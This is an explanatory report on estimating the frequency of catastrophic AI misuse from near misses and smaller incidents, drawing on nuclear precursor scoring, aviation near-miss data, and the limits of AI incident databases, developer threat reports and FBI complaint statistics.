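# Estimating the risk of catastrophic AI misuse from smaller incidents and near misses

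## Why use smaller events to estimate catastrophic AI misuse?

*Misuse* of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm. Examples include a fraudster cloning a voice, a hacker having a model write intrusion code, and a terrorist asking a model for help with a pathogen. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes misuse from accidents by the presence of an adversary who intends the harm. It uses the definition of risk from safety engineering, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. An estimate of the risk of catastrophic misuse therefore needs both a frequency and a severity.

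Definitions of how bad an event must be to count as catastrophic differ by several orders of magnitude. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on developers of the most advanced models, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to the summary in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example of catastrophic harm.

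The frequency of catastrophic misuse is the harder number to estimate, because no such catastrophe has happened, but smaller events are plentiful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, holds over 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, including both accidents and misuse. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, note that benchmark scores indicate whether a model has a capability, but are poor measures of how likely or how damaging its use would be. Experts also need data to calibrate their judgement, and struggle to give informed answers without it. Recorded incidents, by contrast, already give a number of events per year.

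### The exceedance curve

Insurers and safety engineers plot frequency against severity on an *exceedance curve*. The horizontal axis shows the size of the harm, and the vertical axis shows how many events a year are at least that large. An event that causes $10 million of harm is also counted at $1 million, so the curve never rises from left to right. The far right of the curve, where events are rare and harms are large, is the *tail*.

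Analysts usually plot both axes in powers of ten (log-log axes) because losses range from thousands of dollars to billions. A power law appears as a straight line on these axes. Under a power law, each tenfold rise in harm cuts the yearly count by the same factor, 10^α, where α is the *tail exponent*. The count falls tenfold at each step if α = 1 but only about threefold if α = 0.5, so very large events are less rare when α is smaller.

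The simplest model behind such a curve is the compound Poisson process, which *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) borrows from insurance. Events occur at random at a constant average rate of λ per year. Their losses are independent and follow the same distribution G, where G(x) is the probability that a loss is no larger than x. The yearly rate of events with losses above x is then λ × (1 − G(x)), and plotting that rate against x gives the exceedance curve.

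Rare, extreme losses matter even to someone who cares only about average losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) reports that AI incidents per unit of use appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising. Its examples are Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy in 2022, and a 2025 suit against Google over false AI search results, where a Minnesota solar company lost tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Both are malfunctions rather than misuse, and two cases are too few to establish a trend, but the same concern applies to misuse. If the loss distribution has a heavy enough tail, a few huge events account for most of the expected loss, so expected harm can rise even as incidents per use fall.

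### What a clean record excludes

The direct way to estimate how often catastrophic events occur is to count them and divide by the years of observation. For catastrophic AI misuse the count is zero, so this method gives a rate of zero, but a few years of observation is too little evidence to support that estimate.

When no catastrophe has occurred, the standard way to bound the yearly rate is the *rule of three*. Suppose catastrophes arrive at random at a constant rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). The analyst rules out any rate that would make this chance less than 5%. Setting e^(−λT) = 0.05 gives λT = 2.996, so the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/T. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, derives the version for n separate trials, where the bound is 3/n, and notes that the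 same argument gives bounds for Poisson rates. The rule is familiar in medicine, where Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero to use it.

Roughly four years have passed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Four years without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about 3/4, or 0.75 catastrophes a year. Lowering this bound to 0.01 a year would take 300 years without a catastrophe, with nothing relevant changing in that time.

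It is a mistake to use this upper bound as a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, by Quigley, Revie and Dawson, gives the example of a hospital that changes a policy and sees no harm in its next 100 patients. The rule of three caps the risk at 3%, but the most likely value is much closer to zero. The paper proposes 2/(5n) as a better single estimate when nothing has happened in n patients. Applied to T years instead of n patients, this gives 0.4/T, or 0.1 a year after four years without a catastrophe. But four years is too short a record to distinguish well between such rates. The probability of four years without a catastrophe is 96% if the true rate is 0.01 a year (one a century), 67% if it is 0.1 (one a decade), and still 14% if it is 0.5 (one every two years).

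A count of zero also depends on who reports. *Missing data as data* applies the rule of three to crime and points out that zero reported burglaries is much stronger evidence of a low burglary rate when 99% of a population has answered than when 10% has. Investigators might well overlook AI's role in a $10 billion loss, even though nobody would overlook the loss itself. Jackson and colleagues observe that the common portals for tracking software vulnerabilities do not usually record AI's contribution, even where other sources confirm it.

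### Precursors and near misses

Industries with rare, severe accidents faced this problem long ago and began studying less severe events. In estimating misuse risk, a *precursor* is an event that contained some, but not all, of the steps leading to a severe accident or attack. A *near miss* is a precursor that caused little or no harm. If a criminal group uses a model to break into a water utility's network and steals customer records, the break-in is a precursor to an attack on the water supply. If the utility removes the group from its network before the group steals anything, the break-in is also a near miss.

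The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) defines precursors broadly, as all the conditions, events and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents. Some organisations, including the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, use the word only for events above a set severity. If the threshold is too high, significant events go unreported, and if it is too low, false alarms overwhelm the people who must read the reports. The 2004 report also cautions that a precise definition may be impossible for new or immature technologies, which applies well to AI.

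Precursors generally happen much more often than accidents, so they can narrow the uncertainty about how likely an accident is. They are also ambiguous, because each one shows both that a sequence of events leading toward an accident began, which is evidence of danger, and that it stopped, which is evidence of safety. The committee's example is the space shuttle. Foam had broken off the external tank and struck the orbiter on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images. NASA's managers came to regard the strikes as an acceptable risk, and in 2003 a foam strike destroyed Columbia. The 65 strikes could be taken as evidence of either danger or safety until someone assessed how close each had come to causing a burn-through.

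### Two routes to the tail

One way to estimate the rate of catastrophic events is to fit a line or some other tail shape to recorded losses and extend it to sizes that few or no events have reached. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) applied this method to 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, and put the chance of at least one attack as large as that of September 11, 2001 in those years at roughly 11–35%. A recent example from cyber insurance is closer to AI misuse. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) extracted over 150 multi-victim events from insurance claims and used a weighted count of victims as a proxy for economic loss. On their fitted line, events ten times larger are about 5.5 times rarer. They then extended the line to an event 100 times the largest in their data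 and got an average return period of 206 years, with a standard deviation of 621 years. Whether a fitted tail still holds that far beyond the data is a separate question.

The other route is to multiply the yearly number of each type of precursor by its *conditional probability of catastrophe*, the chance that such an event would have ended in catastrophe given what had already happened. Adding up the products for all types gives the yearly rate of catastrophes. If there were 200 precursors a year (an invented figure) and each had a 1 in 20,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, the rate would be 200 ÷ 20,000 = 0.01 a year. The US nuclear regulator has long scored reactor events this way.

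The methods use different parts of the record. A near miss that caused no loss cannot be plotted on a curve of losses, however alarming it was, but the conditional probability that it would have led to catastrophe can still be high. To estimate that probability, analysts have to judge the steps that did not happen, and the Academy's committee warned that they may be wrong about which further events a catastrophe would have needed.

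Carpenter and colleagues warn of the *Lucretius problem*, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They divide possible catastrophes into those already observed, those imagined but not yet seen, and those nobody has imagined. Incident records cover only the first kind. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that insurance underwriters estimate the probability of each and the losses it would cause. A US government terrorism insurance programme already does something similar when it asks insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Henderson and colleagues, by contrast, consider it a strength of power laws that they need no details of future events. A power law can cover a catastrophe that nobody has imagined, provided that it arises from the same process as the recorded losses. Where it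 doesn't, scenarios can supplement the record, though their probabilities then rest on judgement.

### An invented register

A made-up year of data makes the first calculation concrete. Real records are nothing like as tidy.

| Harm of at least | Incidents in the year (invented) |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | 1,000 |
| $1 million | 100 |
| $10 million | 10 |
| $100 million | 1 |

The counts are cumulative, so the 1,000 incidents include the 100 that reached $1 million, and the other 900 fell between $100,000 and $1 million. The goal is to estimate the yearly rate of events of at least $10 billion, ten times the money threshold in the Californian law, but the register contains no events that large.

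Each tenfold rise in harm cuts the count tenfold, so on log-log axes the four points lie on a straight line with α = 1. From $100 million to $10 billion is two more steps of ten. The line passes through 0.1 a year at $1 billion and reaches its target at

1 × (10,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000)^(−1) = 0.01 a year,

or one event a century on average, which is about a 10% chance in any ten years. Four years without such an event cannot contradict this figure, which is 75 times below the ceiling from the rule of three.

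Even this low rate adds substantially to expected losses. On a line with α = 1, every tenfold range of harm contributes the same expected loss, here about $230 million a year ($100 million times the natural logarithm of 10). The line implies about one event between $10 billion and $100 billion every 110 years, but the average annual loss from such events equals that from the 900 smallest incidents combined.

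A rate of 0.01 a year means that one in 100,000 of the incidents that reach $100,000 also reaches $10 billion, as does one in 100 of those that reach $100 million. The straight line gives these conditional probabilities using only how the number of incidents falls as the dollar threshold rises. An analyst who scores incidents individually would have to estimate them from what the attackers did and what stopped them.

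Five assumptions stand behind the 0.01.

1. All harms fit on one scale. Stolen money, damaged systems and deaths must convert into the same dollars before anyone can rank them on one axis.
2. The records are complete, or evenly incomplete. If half of the events at every size are missing, the slope survives and the true rate is simply 0.02. If the missing share varies with size, the slope itself is wrong.
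3. One population of actors produces the events, so that whoever might cause a $10 billion loss differs from the people behind the $100,000 incidents only in how far the harm runs. Henderson and colleagues make the corresponding assumption openly for cyber losses, and call it the key move in their work.
4. The tail has one shape. The line has to stay straight for two powers of ten beyond the $100 million mark, with no bend and no upper limit on the way.
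5. The process is stationary. Attackers, defenders and the AI systems themselves must go on producing events at the same rates and sizes in the forecast years as in the year on record.

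## How do nuclear and aviation safety programmes use precursors?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has scored precursors for more than forty years. Analysts in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme estimate the probability that a fault or upset at a reactor would have ended in core damage, meaning damage to the nuclear fuel from overheating. American aviation programmes collect data on far more near misses, mainly to find hazards rather than to calculate the probability of a disaster.

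### How the NRC scores an event

In 1975 the NRC published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated accident risk from models of how plant equipment could fail. A review group, the Lewis Committee, criticised the study in 1978. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), the committee wanted the agency to make more use of operating data and to apply the same kind of analysis to precursors as they occurred. After the 1979 core damage accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, an inquiry concluded that industry and regulator had to evaluate operating experience systematically, and the NRC set up the programme in response. Its analysts have since scored events as far back as 1969.

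In one of those older events, in September 1977, a relief valve on the reactor's cooling system at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open. The programme estimates the chance of core damage at 1 in 1,000. Eighteen months later, a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island. *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (Corcoran, 2004) points out that every earlier case of a stuck valve was a precursor to a meltdown. But few reactor engineers at the time would have believed that operators could misread the symptoms and cut the flow of cooling water.

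Scoring starts with the *licensee event reports* that federal rules require plant operators to send the NRC after certain kinds of fault or shutdown. Reviewers at the Idaho National Laboratory check each report against a list of criteria. A report passes if it describes an emergency shutdown with complications, an upset that could start a core damage accident (such as a loss of outside power), or the failure of a safety system. It also passes if the operator's own estimate of the risk is high enough, or if the reviewers judge from experience that the event could have led to core damage. About 85% of reports meet none of the criteria and are screened out.

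An NRC analyst then does a simple risk calculation for each remaining report, using pessimistic assumptions. If even that gives a very low risk, the event is not a precursor. The analyst also searches the plant's other reports, up to a year back, for faults that overlapped in time. For example, a backup generator may fail its monthly test and turn out to have been unable to work since the previous test. If the plant's other generator was down for five days of maintenance in that month, the plant had no working backup for those five days, which neither record shows by itself.

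The NRC analyses the events that remain after this review in detail, using a risk model it keeps for every plant. The model starts from possible upsets and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that sequence, and adding up the sequences that end in core damage gives the total. To match the model to the event, the analyst treats equipment that failed as certain to fail and leaves equipment that worked with its usual chance of failing. Suppose a plant loses outside power while one of its two backup generators is broken, and the second generator works. If the second generator had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the crew would then have had a 1 in 20 chance of not restoring power in time (both figures invented), the event's estimated chance of core damage is 1 in 2,000.

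The result is the *conditional core damage probability*, the nuclear version of the conditional probability of catastrophe. Analysts use it when something has started an accident sequence. When equipment was out of order but nothing else happened, they instead calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage over the whole time it lasted. A second analyst and a manager check the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any precursor.

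An event counts as a precursor if it scores at least one in a million, and as a *significant* precursor if it scores at least one in a thousand. For upsets, the precursor threshold can be higher, because the NRC compares them with a standard loss of cooling at the same plant. In March 2024, a transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana shut down the reactor. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) gives the fire a score of 6 in a million, which is below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so it is not among that year's precursors. A loss of power at the South Texas plant in July had a lower score, 4 in a million, but did count as a precursor.

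The most recent significant precursor on the NRC's list was at Davis-Besse again, in 2002. Acid in leaking cooling water had corroded the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Analysts combined this with two other faults discovered on different dates: debris could have clogged the sump that recirculates emergency cooling water, and the high-pressure injection pumps might have degraded while recirculating it. Together they scored 6 in 1,000, which is very high given that no accident had begun. Workers found the damaged lid only while repairing a cracked nozzle. Corcoran lists the signs that people at the plant had failed to connect, including rust-coloured deposits, clogged filters in the radiation monitors and inspections that stopped short.

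### What the programme has found

Plant operators filed 165 reports in 2024, according to Hunter, and reviewers screened out 141. Of the other 24, 16 were not precursors and eight produced nine precursors, because one report covered the same fault at two reactors. Inspectors found a tenth that no operator had reported. Nine of the ten scored between one in a million and one in 100,000. The United States has about 95 commercial reactors, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, so at the 2024 rate a typical reactor would have a precursor about once a decade.

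The programme recorded 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, its lowest total for any ten-year period. The yearly rate showed no significant trend over that decade, though it has fallen considerably since 1969. The long-term decline is clearer among significant precursors. A count of the NRC's list gives 57, of which 41 occurred before 1980, 12 in the 1980s and four since. The NRC also told Congress that no event at a commercial nuclear plant in fiscal 2025 met its criteria for reporting significant precursors.

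Some of the change over time comes from changes in method. Screening rules for the 1970s and 1980s typically excluded equipment failures that left a working backup. Later experience showed that such failures can exceed the one-in-a-million threshold, so the early counts are probably too low. But analysts also used simplified calculations until 1992, which may have exaggerated some scores. These problems are modest for incident data, and the NRC can identify them because it recorded its rules.

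### Adding the scores together

The scores can also give a rate of accidents. The analyst adds up the conditional probabilities of all the precursors and divides by the experience that produced them:

core damage rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ T

Here p₁ to pₙ are the scores and T is the number of *reactor-years*. One reactor running for one year is one reactor-year. In an invented example, 100 reactor-years produced three precursors, with scores of 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. The scores add up to 0.00111, and dividing by 100 gives an estimated rate of 0.0000111 per reactor-year, or about 1.1 in 100,000.

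The first event accounts for 90% of that figure. If it had happened a month after the period ended, the estimate would have been a tenth as large. The risk from real precursors is almost as concentrated. Hunter reports that two losses of outside power account for about 65% of the total risk from the 74 precursors of 2015–2024. On the older list of 57 significant precursors, about two-thirds of the combined score comes from a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which scored 0.4, and a 1978 instrument failure at Rancho Seco in California, which scored 0.3. An estimate based on dozens of precursors can therefore depend on how analysts judged two of them.

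The sum is also biased upwards, because it counts the same danger more than once. In an invented plant design, core damage follows a loss of outside power only if two backup generators both fail, each with a probability of 0.1. In 1,000 losses of power, the expected number of core damage accidents is 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10, but adding up the scores of every event gives a higher total.

| What happened (invented) | Events | Score of each | Sum of scores |
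|---|---|---|---|
| Both generators worked | 810 | 0.01 | 8.1 |
| Only the first failed | 90 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Only the second failed | 90 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Both failed | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| All events | 1,000 | | 36.1 |

The total is 36.1, more than three times the true number. The 10 accidents in the bottom row account for all the harm, and the rows above contain predictions of those same accidents from earlier points in the sequence. Leaving out the accidents themselves and the 810 events in which nothing failed still gives 18. Each further barrier of the same kind would nearly double the overcount. More data would not change this bias.

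Risk analysts including Vicki Bier, Roger Cooke and Louis Goossens have worked on this problem of overcounting. One solution is to score events at a single point in the sequence. Multiplying all 1,000 losses of power by 0.01 gives 10 accidents, and so does multiplying the 100 failures of the first generator by 0.1. The analyst must choose the point in advance and ignore the extra information in events that went further. Another solution is to use the events to estimate the parts of the model. The generators failed 200 times in 2,000 attempts to start, and putting that rate of 0.1 into the model also gives 10 accidents. This method uses all the data, but it assumes that the generators fail independently, so the estimate is too low if one flood can disable both.

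The same mistake can occur on a smaller scale within a single score. The NRC's models already include a backup generator being out for maintenance 1.48% of the time, or about 32 hours in three months. An analyst who finds that one generator was out for 15 hours while the other was broken must not simply add those hours to the risk, because the model already accounts for them. The NRC has instructions for such cases.

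### Near misses in aviation

The Aviation Safety Reporting System is the best-known American collection of aviation near misses. NASA manages it, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, and pilots and controllers submit reports voluntarily. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes how the system encourages people to report their own mistakes. Staff remove the names of people and airlines, and the FAA agrees not to suspend the certificate of a pilot who reports an unintentional violation. The FAA also runs a separate system for near midair collisions, where a pilot's own report can lead to enforcement action, so the same near miss may appear in one database but not the other.

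Voluntary reports are good for finding hazards that nobody was looking for. Analysts used them to discover that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even at the prescribed distance. The warning did not reach the right officials at the FAA, which acted only after several accidents. The number of reports rises and falls with the incentives to file them, so Tamuz cautions against treating it as a measure of safety. Automatic surveillance by radar counts events more reliably but provides less explanation of them. It can also miss events that fall outside its definitions. Controllers at La Guardia did not report one near miss over the airport because it did not technically qualify as an operational error.

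On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided on the approach to Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. Six weeks later, the head of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, announced that commercial aircraft and helicopters had been involved in 15,214 close-proximity events near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, FlightGlobal reported. The number became the standard evidence that everyone should have foreseen the collision. The NTSB's investigators found several other counts, which Price (2026) presented to the board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. The table converts her monthly figures to yearly ones.

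| Source | What it counted near the airport | Events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Army safety system | Army helicopter mishaps and near misses | 0 |
| Reports by pilots and controllers | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | just over 18 |
| Position data | Airplane and helicopter within 500 feet | about 67 |
| Position data | Within 1,000 feet | about 790 |
| Position data | Within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | about 4,700 |

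The well-known figure of 15,214 events in 39 months appears to use the widest definition, because it and the last row both work out to 390 events a month. Price notes that there was no standard definition of a close encounter. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* recommends that the FAA write one and publish a database of such encounters. It also lists the FAA's failure to review the available data among the causes of the accident.

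The data were a good reason to move the helicopter route, but they were not enough to determine the probability of a collision. Aircraft came within 500 feet of each other 5.6 times a month, or about 480 times between January 2018 and February 2025, and there was one collision. If each encounter has the same independent chance of becoming a collision, one collision is consistent with any probability from about 1 in 19,000 to 1 in 90 (a 95% interval). Before the accident, when there had been no collisions, the data set no lower limit above zero.

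A nuclear-style analysis could have narrowed this range by examining the protections that keep an encounter from becoming a collision. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes how several of them failed within about two minutes. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters. Poor radio reception kept the helicopter crew from hearing that the jet was circling to another runway, and a 0.8-second microphone click blocked most of the instruction to pass behind the jet. The controller also expected the helicopter to keep clear, because its crew had reported the jet in sight and leaving separation to pilots had worked many times before. People had come to treat thousands of harmless encounters as evidence of safety, as they had with foam strikes on the space shuttle.

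### Is there a fixed ratio of minor to major accidents?

If the ratio of minor to serious events were fixed, this scoring would be unnecessary, because anyone could estimate the number of serious events by counting the minor ones and dividing. The idea of a fixed ratio goes back to *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), in which H. W. Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, claimed that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Tamuz connects the book with the belief, long part of engineering culture, that only chance separates a near accident from an accident. Corcoran offers a modern version, in which events become about ten times rarer with each step up in severity, and acknowledges that it rests on anecdotal experience. The invented register in the previous section uses the same tenfold step.

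The Washington data are hard to reconcile with any natural ratio of near misses to collisions. Depending on which row of the table defines a near miss, there were 0, 18, 67, 790 or 4,700 around the airport in a year. Halving the distance from 1,000 to 500 feet cuts the count about twelvefold. The ratio therefore depends partly on how a near miss is defined. It could still be useful if the definition and the mix of events stayed the same.

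A drop in minor precursors can leave most of the risk in place. Without the 72 lower-scoring reactor precursors of 2015–2024, the number of precursors would have been 97% lower, but the total risk only about 35% lower. Counts can also rise without a matching rise in risk. Failures of backup generators produced 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, equal to the highest three-year total on record, yet the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's yearly index of the total risk from precursors shows no significant trend over the decade.

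Heinrich's other claim, that small and large accidents share their causes, has more support. Pilots and controllers around Washington had reported crowded airspace, radio trouble, combined controller positions and helicopters flying too high, and all four featured in the collision. Near-accidents involving aircraft flying behind Boeing 757s also preceded accidents with the same cause. But a shared cause does not determine the odds of an accident, so small events are better evidence of how one might start than of how often it will. At Three Mile Island, for example, the stuck valve was a familiar fault, but the operators' misreading of it was not.

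### Why scoring works for reactors

Engineers have diagrams of a reactor's safety equipment and can list the ways that equipment can fail to cool the fuel. This lets the NRC settle arguments about what would have happened next. An operator who claims that the crew could have used an extra pump must show that procedures for it existed at the time, that the crew had trained on it and that there was time to start it. There is no comparable diagram of the steps between a criminal's break-in at a water utility and a mass poisoning.

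Reporting is also compulsory, and inspectors at the plants can find what the reports leave out. Some overlapping faults still escape notice, because operators do not usually have to report the failure of a part that has a working duplicate. But the NRC knows how many reactors it watches and for how long, so it has a reliable T for the formula's denominator, which the voluntary aviation reports do not provide.

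The plant models have improved over decades of use because each detailed analysis compares a model with a real event, and analysts correct the model where the two disagree. The models are still incomplete. The NRC finished adding earthquakes in 2017 and began to consider high winds in 2020. Most models still leave out fires inside the plant, although a fire produced the highest score on the list of significant precursors. Analysts have to estimate fire risk separately. A further test is how well the scores predict actual core damage.

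Finally, these models do not include anyone trying to cause an accident. The NRC's programme does not evaluate security-related reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System excludes sabotage. Probabilities of equipment failure make sense for a storm because its timing does not depend on whether the equipment is working. If a generator is out for maintenance 1.48% of the time, a storm has about a 1.5% chance of arriving while it is out. A saboteur with the maintenance schedule can time an attack for the outage, which makes the chance close to 100%, and can try a different plan if the first attempt fails. To score a case of AI misuse in the same way, an analyst would have to estimate what the attacker would do next.

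## What records of AI misuse exist, and what does each one count?

No one keeps a record of AI misuse comparable to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's record of reactor faults. Analysts have to rely on public databases of AI incidents, threat reports from AI developers, and crime statistics. These sources count different things, including news events, banned groups of accounts, and victims' complaints, so their totals can't be added together to get the number of incidents a year.

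### Public incident databases

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database at any time, and its editors decide whether to add it. An event qualifies if it harmed or nearly harmed people, property or the environment, or allegedly did so, and if it involved an AI system (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). In 2024 the database held over 750 incidents, backed by more than 3,000 published reports.

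Entries vary widely in how much misuse they cover. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists the entries behind ten cases. One entry covers all the sexualised fake images that thousands of unconnected users made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Four entries cover influence campaigns funded by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Editors can also give a single fake video its own entry if enough has been written about it. The number of entries can therefore double without misuse doubling.

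The rules for including incidents also change. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* contrasts aviation, which has settled definitions, with AI, where editors accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. Any rise in recorded incidents over the years may therefore be partly due to changes in the rules.

The AI Incident Tracker from MIT reuses the same incidents, so it is not independent evidence of how many occur. A language model sorts them by cause, type of risk and severity of harm, and labels about half as intentional. Malicious actors are the largest category, and the vast majority of those cases are fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. MIT warns that voluntary reporting biases the sample. Fraud may dominate because it is the most common misuse or because victims and journalists recognise it easily, and we cannot tell which from the database.

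The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched its own monitor in 2023. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe it as crawling the web for media reports of AI incidents and classifying them. Nobody has to submit a case, but the monitor can only find cases that journalists chose to cover. Journalists may stop reporting voice-cloning fraud, for example, once it becomes common. A collection of news stories also lacks a denominator, such as the number of users, queries or attempted attacks, by which to divide the count.

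### Developers' threat reports

AI developers can see misuse that never reaches the press, because it happens on their own systems. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The basic unit is an operation or the group behind it, and one operation can have a very large number of victims. In one case, a criminal broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. In another, Russian-linked spies targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government body. These numbers describe what the attackers took, which is easier to count than the resulting damage.

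Anthropic states that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They are useful for learning what attackers can do, but not as a sample of misuse in general. For example, AI directly carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the cyber operations described. That may not be true of most AI-assisted intrusions, since novel attacks are more likely to get into the report. Dividing the number of cases by the number of Claude users would give the rate at which Anthropic writes up cases, not the rate of misuse.

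This kind of selection can badly distort an exceedance curve. Suppose a developer knew about every incident in the invented register and published a few from each size range, favouring the largest.

| Harm | Incidents in the register (invented) | Cases published (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 to $1 million | 900 | 22 |
| $1 million to $10 million | 90 | 7 |
| $10 million to $100 million | 9 | 2 |
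| $100 million or more | 1 | 1 |

The report contains 32 cases, of which 10 caused at least $1 million in harm, 3 at least $10 million and 1 at least $100 million. The count falls only about threefold for each tenfold rise in harm, so α appears to be 0.5 instead of 1. Extrapolating at that rate gives 1 × 100^(−0.5) = 0.1 events a year of at least $10 billion, ten times the 0.01 estimated from the full register. The estimate is too high even though every published case is accurate and the largest incident is included.

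OpenAI publishes similar reports, which count banned accounts or clusters of related accounts. Its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a romance scam run from Cambodia that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scam appears to have taken in thousands of dollars a day, but the evidence is mainly what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify it. The report also describes a single account linked to Chinese law enforcement. Its user was editing progress reports on a campaign against dissidents that appeared to involve at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts.

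OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, covers only two clusters, both influence campaigns. OpenAI graded them by how far their posts had spread, and both got the lowest grade on its scale, which is for activity that stays on one platform. The February and June reports therefore have no common unit for measuring harm. The fall to two cases in June does not show whether misuse fell, because OpenAI chooses each report's topic.

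### Official loss statistics

Crime statistics are better suited to estimating losses because the agency that compiles them does not pick cases for being interesting. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 AI-related complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That is about 2% of the roughly one million complaints the centre received and 4% of the $20.9 billion lost. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that the bureau had not published such a figure before, so the data cannot yet show a trend.

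The FBI counts complaints. Victims decide whether to file one, some file twice, and FBI analysts review complaints as they see fit. A complaint counts as AI-related if it refers to artificial intelligence, so a fake investment fund that advertises an "AI trading robot" could count even if its owners never used AI. A scam that used a cloned voice may be left out, because a victim who cannot tell that the voice was cloned has no reason to mention AI. Investment scams with a reported AI link cost $632 million, against more than $8 billion for all investment scams. The FBI takes this gap as a sign that many victims do not realise AI may be involved. That is plausible, but the gap would also exist if most investment scams did not use AI.

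The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $40,000, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which are among the most costly crimes on the list, make up 19% of the AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints, so the higher average doesn't show that AI doubles what a fraudster can steal.

The FBI's figures show almost no damage from hacking. They list 16 ransomware complaints that mention AI, with total losses of zero. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The total is zero partly because the FBI's ransomware figures normally exclude the costs of lost business, staff time, equipment and repairs, and because some victims report no loss at all. An attack that closed a hospital for a week could therefore be recorded as a zero loss.

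Even for fraud, the totals are not enough to draw an exceedance curve, which requires the size of each loss or at least the number of losses above several thresholds. The FBI gives a count above one threshold for complaints involving cryptocurrency, reporting that 18,589 of 181,565 complainants lost more than $100,000. The same count for AI-related complaints would give the first real point on a curve like the one in the invented register. Large losses also strongly affect the totals. Wei and Heim cite a $25.6 million AI-assisted scam, reported in 2024, that equals 85% of everything businesses reported losing in 2025 to email and payment scams involving AI.

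The statistics include the total number of complaints, so they can be used to calculate AI's share of reported internet crime, but not the chance that a given user of an AI system will commit a crime with it or that a given attempt will succeed.

### When is an incident caused by AI?

The FBI counts a complaint if it mentions AI, and the AI Incident Database counts an incident if an AI system was allegedly involved. A stricter test is whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Gomez and colleagues excluded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Indian police had disrupted, because it failed their test of causation. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. A register with a looser test would have included the case. Incidents close to catastrophic severity are rare, so including or excluding one can change the risk estimate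 considerably.

Anthropic describes AI's *uplift* as how much more harm was caused with AI than would have been caused without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. If people using AI cause λ₁ events a year above some level of harm, and would have caused λ₀ without it, AI adds λ₁ − λ₀ events a year. Even a perfect register would give only λ₁, not λ₀. If 800 of the 1,000 incidents in the invented register would have happened anyway, AI added 200, but the register doesn't show which ones.

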